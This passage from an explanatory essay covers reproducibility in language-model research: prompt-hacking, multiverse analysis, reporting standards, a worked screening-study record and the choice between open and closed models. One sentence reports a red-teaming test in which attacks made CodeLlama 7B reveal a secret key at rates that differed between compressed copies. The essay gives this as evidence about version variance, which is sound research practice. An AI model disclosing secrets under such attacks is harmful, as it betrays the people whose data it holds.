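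Another option is to report every configuration tried. If a researcher tested 40 prompts and two gave a significant result, readers can see that chance alone would produce about that many at the 5 percent level. If she reports only one of the two, it looks like a discovery. Full reporting takes little effort and doesn't restrict how she works, but it depends on her honesty and on a complete log. Runs made in a chat window before the project officially began are especially easy to leave out.

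A *multiverse analysis* shows the result under all reasonable combinations of choices. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) applies this method to an earlier study, using 960 combinations of decisions that cover three kinds of text classifier, including language models, and two kinds of regression. If nearly all combinations give a similar effect, the effect can't be due to a single prompt. But a finding whose sign changes from one prompt to the next is fragile, even if the researcher's preferred prompt gives a very small p-value.

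This used to take a lot of work, but *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) argues that AI agents can now make it routine and that such reporting should accompany any AI-generated analysis. Labelling needn't cost much either. Baumann and colleagues paid about $520 for all their labels and confidence scores from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, covering about 145,000 texts with several prompts each.

Thomas and colleagues object that someone still has to decide which configurations are reasonable, and can choose a set that favours the desired result. Registering the set in advance largely solves this. But configurations can still share a bias, so agreement between forty prompts is much weaker evidence than agreement between forty independent studies. A multiverse analysis can also obscure a good measurement by including many bad ones, so it makes sense to include only configurations that reach a minimum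 accuracy on gold labels.

For a study of existing texts, the best default is probably to register a set of prompts and at least two models, run all of them and report every result. Preregistering for the next model also helps when the claim is surprising or the researcher has a strong interest in the outcome.

### Room for legitimate refinement

One could object that these safeguards discourage researchers from improving their prompts. First prompts are often bad, and a researcher who has to keep hers may publish a false result because an instruction was missing. The screening team left the rule on trials with mixed ages out of its first prompt, and it would be absurd to forbid the team from adding it.

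The safeguards all allow researchers to revise a prompt, but they limit what researchers may look at while revising and when they have to stop. The team can revise its prompt as often as it likes on the development set, where it sees screening errors but not the effect of exercise. It added the rule on mixed ages because the reviewers' criteria contained it, and would have done so whatever the studies had found. Adding the rule because the included trials then showed a larger benefit would have been prompt-hacking.

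These motives are easier to keep apart if the person revising the prompt can't see the result. In the manifesto example, a colleague could remove the party names and give her only the sentences and gold labels. She could then improve accuracy without knowing how each change affects the difference between the parties.

This prevents motivated choices but not unequal errors. The model in that example wrongly labelled 12 percent of one party's remaining sentences and 5 percent of the other's. A check on 100 gold-labelled sentences per party would usually not show a statistically significant difference between those rates. Even researchers who refine a prompt honestly may therefore need a larger labelled sample or a statistical correction before they use its labels in a regression.

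Sometimes a researcher discovers a real fault only after seeing the main result. For example, she might find that the rule for reading the model's answers counted every "unclear" as "no". She should fix the fault and report the result before and after the change. If the conclusion depends on the fix, she can treat the conclusion as exploratory and test the corrected prompt on texts she hasn't analysed.

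Work with a conclusive check, such as a proof in Lean, needs none of these restrictions.

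## What to record and publish, and what researchers do now

A reader who sees only the final prompt and its score can't tell honest refinement from prompt-hacking. She also needs to know which other prompts the researchers tried, how many times they ran each one and why they stopped revising. Few papers include all of this, and many omit even the exact version of the model.

### What published papers leave out

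Korn, Metzger and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*, examined 286 papers from the three leading software engineering conferences since 2022. They also surveyed people who had reviewed papers for those conferences, and analysed 89 replies. The reviewers could call each practice essential, desirable, exceptional or not recommended. The last column gives the share who agreed with the rating that the practice ended up with:

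| Practice | Papers that follow it | Rating | Reviewers who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the model | 92% | Essential | 98% |
| Give its exact version | 16% | Essential | 82% |
| Print the exact prompts | 58% | Essential | 69% |
| Describe the prompts and their structure | 66% | Essential | 88% |
| Justify the structure or wording | 51% | Essential | 55% |
| Name the prompting techniques | 62% | Essential | 62% |
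| Discuss prompting as a threat to validity | 22% | Essential | 61% |
| Compare several models | 57% | Desirable | 61% |
| Explain how the authors refined the prompt | 45% | Desirable | 52% |
| Test several wordings and report the results | 43% | Desirable | 44% |
| Use automatic prompt tuning | 5% | Exceptional | 45% |

The largest gap concerns the version. "GPT-4" didn't count as one, because several dated snapshots share that name.

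The reviewers were much less strict about prompt testing and refinement. Only 29 percent thought it essential to explain how a prompt was refined. Fewer than half considered testing several wordings a requirement, though the article gives 44 percent once as the share who called it essential and once as the share who called it desirable. This seems too lenient for any paper that reports a score, since picking the best of many prompts inflates the score.

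Only 15 percent of the people Korn and colleagues contacted completed the survey, and those with a strong interest in language models may have been more likely to reply. Practice may also have improved since, because many of the papers were probably written by mid-2024. Software engineering is not unusual, though. Kim describes measures from a single run as commonly used in financial economics.

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) looked for nine pitfalls in 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found at least one pitfall in every paper. Two reviewers assessed each paper independently, then resolved their disagreements.

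| Pitfall | Papers affected, of 72 | Of these, papers that discuss it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little detail to identify the model | 62 | 0 |
| Test data that may have been in the training data | 47 | 10 |
| Conclusions about models that the authors didn't test | 34 | 5 |
| Inputs cut short to fit the model's limit | 24 | 10 |
| One fixed prompt for all models, or an inadequate one | 23 | 5 |
| Reliance on features unrelated to the task | 22 | 2 |
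| Unchecked training data from the internet | 20 | 0 |
| Labels from a model that nobody validated | 15 | 9 |
| Training on text written by language models | 10 | 0 |

These counts include papers in which the pitfall was only likely, including 27 of the 47 cases of possible leakage. In those 27, the test data were typically online before the model's training ended, but nobody could show that the model had seen them. The finding that papers leave out model details is firmer, because a reader can check it by reading the papers.

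Evertz and colleagues tested how much a missing model version can matter by repeating a study of hate speech detection that had named its model only as GPT-4. The method found 82 percent of the hateful posts with the snapshot gpt-4-0613 but 41 percent with gpt-4-0125-preview, though fewer of the posts flagged with the later snapshot were harmless. The later snapshot seems to have applied a stricter definition of hate, which a different prompt might have corrected. But a reader who knows only that the study used GPT-4 can't tell which of these results to expect.

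Open models have a similar problem because people often download compressed copies, whose parameters use fewer bits, and these copies can behave differently. When Evertz and colleagues tried to make CodeLlama 7B reveal a secret key, the attacks succeeded 15 percent of the time on one distributor's four-bit copy and 58 percent on another's.

### What the reporting standards require

Korn and colleagues turned their survey into a guideline that requires what the reviewers rated essential and recommends what they rated desirable. The guideline has no item for the number of runs, the date, the temperature or the stopping rule.

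Twenty-two researchers wrote *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) and last revised it in May 2026. The guidelines require authors to report the exact version, the date of the experiment and every setting they configured. They also recommend reporting default values, because providers can change them. Authors must publish all the prompts used in the study, and should publish the full outputs.

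The requirements for rejected prompts are weaker. Researchers should explain how they developed the final prompt and, if they tested several versions, how they compared them. If the early prompts are lost, a summary is enough. Baltes and colleagues suggest a changelog that lists each version with the reason for the change, but don't require one.

In political science, *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) recommends that researchers run their tasks several times, report the variation and choose the number of runs according to how uncertain the results turn out to be. A replication then succeeds if its results fall within margins set beforehand, such as two standard deviations from the original mean.

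That margin is stricter when the original team made fewer runs. If they made five runs and another team runs the same configuration once more, the new score will fall outside the two-standard-deviation band about 14 percent of the time, assuming scores follow a normal distribution, even though nothing has changed. If the mean and standard deviation came from a very large number of runs, that would happen only 5 percent of the time. A reader therefore can't interpret a failed replication without knowing how many runs the original team made. The rule also makes noisy results easier to replicate than precise ones, so a successful replication doesn't show that the original measurement was good.

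Other fields have their own standards. In medicine, TRIPOD-LLM covers studies that use language models for prediction. Baltes and colleagues decided that software engineering needed a different standard, because TRIPOD-LLM includes items such as usability in clinical care but gives no guidance on the software around the model. GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for the behavioural sciences, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in June 2026. MCML (2026), a German research centre for machine learning, presents it as a common standard that should make studies easier to evaluate, compare and reproduce. Coqueret and colleagues propose a standard for economics and finance that covers both the article and its replication package, the files that let others repeat the analysis. They also offer guidance for the journal editors who check those packages.

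Formal publication rules tend to be less detailed. The Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes many computer science journals and conference papers, requires authors to fully disclose any use of generative AI to create content. Naming the tool in the acknowledgements can be enough to meet this requirement, but readers can't learn from that how well the tool worked.

The stopping rule, which sets when a team will stop revising its prompt, deserves more attention than it gets. Readers can see from a log of ten prompts what the team tried, but not whether it stopped there because it had planned to or because it liked the tenth result. A dated note stating the rule, written before the first revision, can show which it was and takes a minute to write.

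### A complete record of a screening study

Suppose the team reviewing exercise and depression has finished its screening. Its record might start like this, with an invented model and invented results:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Model X, snapshot 2026-09-14, through the provider's API; requested and returned names identical in every run |
| Settings | Medium reasoning effort, no tools, one abstract per prompt; temperature fixed by the provider at an unknown value |
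| Reading rule | Last line must be "include" or "exclude"; anything else counts as "include" |
| Dates | Prompt revision 5–9 October 2026, test 12–14 October, screening 15–16 October |
| Gold labels | 600 random abstracts (200 for development, 400 for the test), plus 60 relevant ones from earlier reviews for development only |
| Success criterion | Average recall of at least 95 percent, then as few irrelevant inclusions as possible |
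| Stopping rule, set on 2 October | At most ten prompts; stop earlier if one reaches the required recall and the next is no better |

The development set contains 68 relevant abstracts and 192 irrelevant ones. The team ran every prompt five times on all of them. Each entry below is an average, with the lowest and highest run in brackets:

| Prompt | Change and reason | Relevant abstracts found | Irrelevant abstracts included | Decision |
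|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criteria from the review protocol | 57 (55–59) | 14 (12–16) | Revise |
| 2 | Adds the rule on mixed-age trials, missing from prompt 1 | 63 (62–65) | 15 (13–17) | Keep |
| 3 | Adds four worked examples to prompt 2, to reduce irrelevant inclusions | 61 (58–63) | 12 (10–14) | Reject: finds fewer relevant abstracts |
| 4 | Adds to prompt 2 an instruction to include abstracts that give no ages, a common cause of misses | 66 (65–67) | 21 (19–24) | Freeze after prompt 5 |
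| 5 | Shortens prompt 4, to see whether its length matters | 66 (64–67) | 22 (19–25) | Reject: no better |

The rest of the record describes what happened after that:

- **Test.** The team ran prompt 4 five times on the 400 test abstracts. Four runs found 15 of the 16 relevant abstracts and one found all 16. The runs included between 37 and 44 of the 384 irrelevant ones. The decision changed between runs for 22 abstracts.
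- **Screening.** The team ran prompt 4 once on each of the other 4,400 abstracts. The model included 611 and excluded 3,789. Nine of the inclusions were outputs without a clear decision.
- **Audit.** Two reviewers read the 611 included abstracts, mixed with 1,000 random ones from the excluded pile, without knowing the model's decisions. They found 167 relevant abstracts among the inclusions and two among the 1,000 exclusions.
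- **Human interventions.** A team member tried about 30 abstracts in a chat window in September and kept no copy. On 6 October the reviewers rechecked six doubtful development labels without seeing the model's answers, and changed two. On 15 October the team resent 212 requests that had returned an error.
- **Files.** The team published all five prompts, the gold labels, the analysis code and the outputs of all 12,900 completed runs from October.

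Many papers would reduce all this to one sentence: "We screened the abstracts with a large language model, which achieved a recall of 95 percent." That would be true, but it would omit that the figure came from 16 relevant abstracts. If a single run finds 15 of 16, the 95 percent confidence interval for recall is 70 to almost 100 percent.

The audit provides better evidence. It found two relevant abstracts in 1,000, which suggests that the model missed about eight among the 3,789 it excluded. The upper end of the 95 percent interval is about 27. Recall on the 4,400 abstracts was therefore probably around 95 percent and unlikely to have been below 86 percent. A team that tried fifty prompts and reported the best score could also have truthfully given the same one-sentence account.

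Korn and colleagues used models to select papers for their own study, and their account of this is much better than a one-sentence mention. They publish the full prompt, the exact versions of the three models, the temperature, and each model's precision and recall. They kept a paper if any of the three models included it, which gave a combined recall of 98.28 percent. The percentages imply that this check involved 58 relevant papers and that the three models together missed one.

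The article doesn't report how many times each model read a paper, or how the rejected prompts scored. The researchers chose the prompt with the highest recall and seem to have measured that recall on the same papers, so it is probably somewhat too high. The best model's recall is 84.83 percent in the text but 94.83 percent in the table. Only the second figure is possible with 58 papers, because 55 of 58 is 94.83 percent. Publishing the counts would have helped readers spot the error.

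Some recent papers publish other parts of a good record. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) lists the model name requested from each of six services, the name returned, and the three minutes in which all the calls were made, and it marks undisclosed settings as unknown. For one model, the requested and returned names were both "mistral-large-latest", a label that can later point to a different model, so the record doesn't identify the version used.

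*Lessons from Luck* (2026) has a public package of 74 files, including every prompt, the preregistration and the records of the pilot study. A list of the files' checksums, which are short codes computed from their contents, comes with proof of its date, so anyone can confirm that the files haven't changed since then. Readers can't tell from the checksums whether the researcher left out a failed attempt, so they still have to trust that none is missing.

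### Recording how researchers use an assistant

The screening team could keep such a tidy record because its prompt stayed fixed and every abstract had a correct label. A scientist who uses a model as an assistant asks many different questions, reacts to the answers and may not know whether they are right.

Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues (2025), in *EAIRA*, describe a methodology for this situation, developed at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. It combines four kinds of evaluation:

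1. Multiple-choice questions test the breadth of a model's knowledge, and software can mark them.
2. Open questions with known solutions test its depth, reasoning and code.
3. In lab-style experiments, researchers work through a realistic problem with the model and analyse its responses in detail.
4. Field-style experiments collect many such sessions from scientists in different fields, and software summarises the scientists' assessments.

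The evaluations cover seven research tasks, from posing a question to writing the report. Benchmarks can include thousands of questions and are easy to repeat, but they only work for questions whose answers are already known. The lab-style experiments address this limitation with problems such as solving differential equations, where an expert can see at which step the model went wrong. The field-style experiments, with sessions from more than 100 researchers, can show whether such a failure is common or specific to one problem.

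The methodology dates from February 2025, so many of its questions may be too easy for current models, but the combination still makes sense. Its main weakness is that field sessions are hard to compare. If volunteers choose their own problems and follow-up questions, one model may get better ratings only because its users had easier problems or wrote clearer requests. Giving several researchers the same problems and assigning the models at random would reduce this bias.

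A useful record of such a session includes the full transcript and a note of what the researcher already knew about the answer. Without that note, a reader can't tell whether the model found the solution or the researcher steered it there.

### Burden, confidential data and long transcripts

Most of this record can go into supplementary files to save space in the paper, and a script can save the prompts and outputs automatically. At 8 kilobytes each, the screening team's 12,900 outputs would take up about 100 megabytes. Researchers still have to write down the reason for each change themselves. This takes a few minutes per prompt if they do it at the time, but reconstructing the reasons a year later is much harder.

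*Guidelines for Reporting and Reviewing*, which addresses research on human-computer interaction, says researchers should report the prompts that affect a reader's ability to check the main claims, but need not document every minor feature, such as a button that summarises text. This limit is sensible for a paper about a large software system, but it would hardly shorten the record of a labelling study, where nearly every prompt affects the labels and therefore the result. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, in *Large Language Models*, warn that seemingly innocuous choices of model and prompt can produce dramatically different estimates if there is no validation sample to reveal the errors.

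Confidential data are a more serious obstacle, because a hospital can't publish patient notes and a publisher may not allow a team to redistribute abstracts. Baltes and colleagues let researchers replace names and proprietary material with placeholders, provided they mark the changes. Baltes and colleagues also accept summaries and representative examples where full disclosure is impossible. The model version, instructions, number of runs and error counts rarely contain anything confidential, so a hospital team can usually publish them.

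For models that researchers have trained further on their own data, Lars Vilhuber's slides *Reproducibility in an AI World* recommend preserving both the tuned model and the data it produced. But he asks whether privacy allows the model's release. A model trained on patient notes, for example, may reproduce parts of them. He also notes that Hugging Face, where many people share models, has no preservation policy, so a copy there may not last.

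Agents' records are hard to review because they are so long. Baltes and colleagues distinguish an interaction log, which contains the messages to and from the model, from a runtime trace, which lists the tools it used, with their inputs and results. A reader needs both to find out whether the model or a tool solved a problem. But the tokens in Claude's enzyme search amount to roughly 160 million words, which is more than any reviewer will read.

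Publishing the trace is still worthwhile because software can search it. Partly for this reason, Baltes and colleagues recommend a standard format, and they cite a dataset of 120 runs by three coding agents in a common format. For human readers, the researchers can add a short list of every point where a person gave the agent a new instruction, corrected it or chose between its results. In the dispute over the enzymes, such a list would have shown how much the scientists guided the search.

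### Open and closed models

A complete record can't bring back a model that its provider has withdrawn. Both versions of GPT-3.5 in the 2023 study of ChatGPT's supposed decline are gone, according to Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*. They argue that closed models, which people can use only through a provider's service, are generally unsuitable for research that draws conclusions about language models. They give three reasons:

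- The model behind a name can change or disappear, so an old result may tell us nothing about the current model.
- A commercial product can contain hidden instructions, filters, search tools and other components, so a researcher can't tell whether the language model or something around it produced the behaviour.
- The service usually returns only text, while many tests require the probabilities that the model assigned to different continuations.

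They illustrate the third problem with a camper who forgets her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. Leaves would work, but water wouldn't. To test whether a model distinguishes the two, a researcher can compare the probabilities it assigns to each word. The model's most probable continuation may be neither word, and asking the model which is better is a different test.

An open-weight model solves many of these problems because a researcher can keep a copy, run it without the extra components and read the probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues therefore advise researchers to use one wherever possible. They also want reviewers to treat a failure to address these problems as valid grounds for rejection. Baltes and colleagues usually regard a missing version or setting as a reason to request only a minor revision.

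Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for some purposes, such as showing that a system can do something or producing a proof that others can check. Studies of how chatbots affect people should use the chatbots people actually talk to. A closed model can also serve as a high but unstable benchmark for open ones.

The case for closed models is stronger than this in research that isn't about language models. The screening team wants to know which abstracts belong in its review. Its test and audit measure the errors in those decisions, and its archive preserves the decisions. If the provider later withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the screening exactly, but the error estimates will be as good as before. Ludwig and colleagues likewise get valid estimates by combining a validation sample with the model's outputs. They are stricter about forecasting, where researchers have to choose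 a model that can't have seen the later events in its training, because a model that had seen them could seem to predict them.

Stored outputs also help when the study is about the models themselves. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) archived every response, so others can repeat the analysis exactly without access to the models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) treats its stored measurements as the reference for checking the paper's numbers, and its code and protocol as the reference for repeating the study on new models. When a closed model disappears, researchers mainly lose the ability to ask it new questions, and an archive can't restore that.

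Using an open model doesn't guarantee repeatable results either. Higton and colleagues got unstable labels from open models through OpenRouter, so Michaelov and colleagues are too optimistic when they write that services hosting open-weight models resolve the versioning problem. A researcher can be sure the model stays the same between runs only if she runs it herself or uses a host that fixes and reports its hardware, its software and how it compresses the model.

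Baltes and colleagues recommend including an open model as a baseline, which is a good compromise. The screening team could run one on its development abstracts and revise the prompt for it. If the open model found about as many relevant studies as the closed one, the team should use it, because others could then apply the same screening to new abstracts years later. If it missed clearly more, the closed model would be better for the review, and the team could publish the open model's results too.
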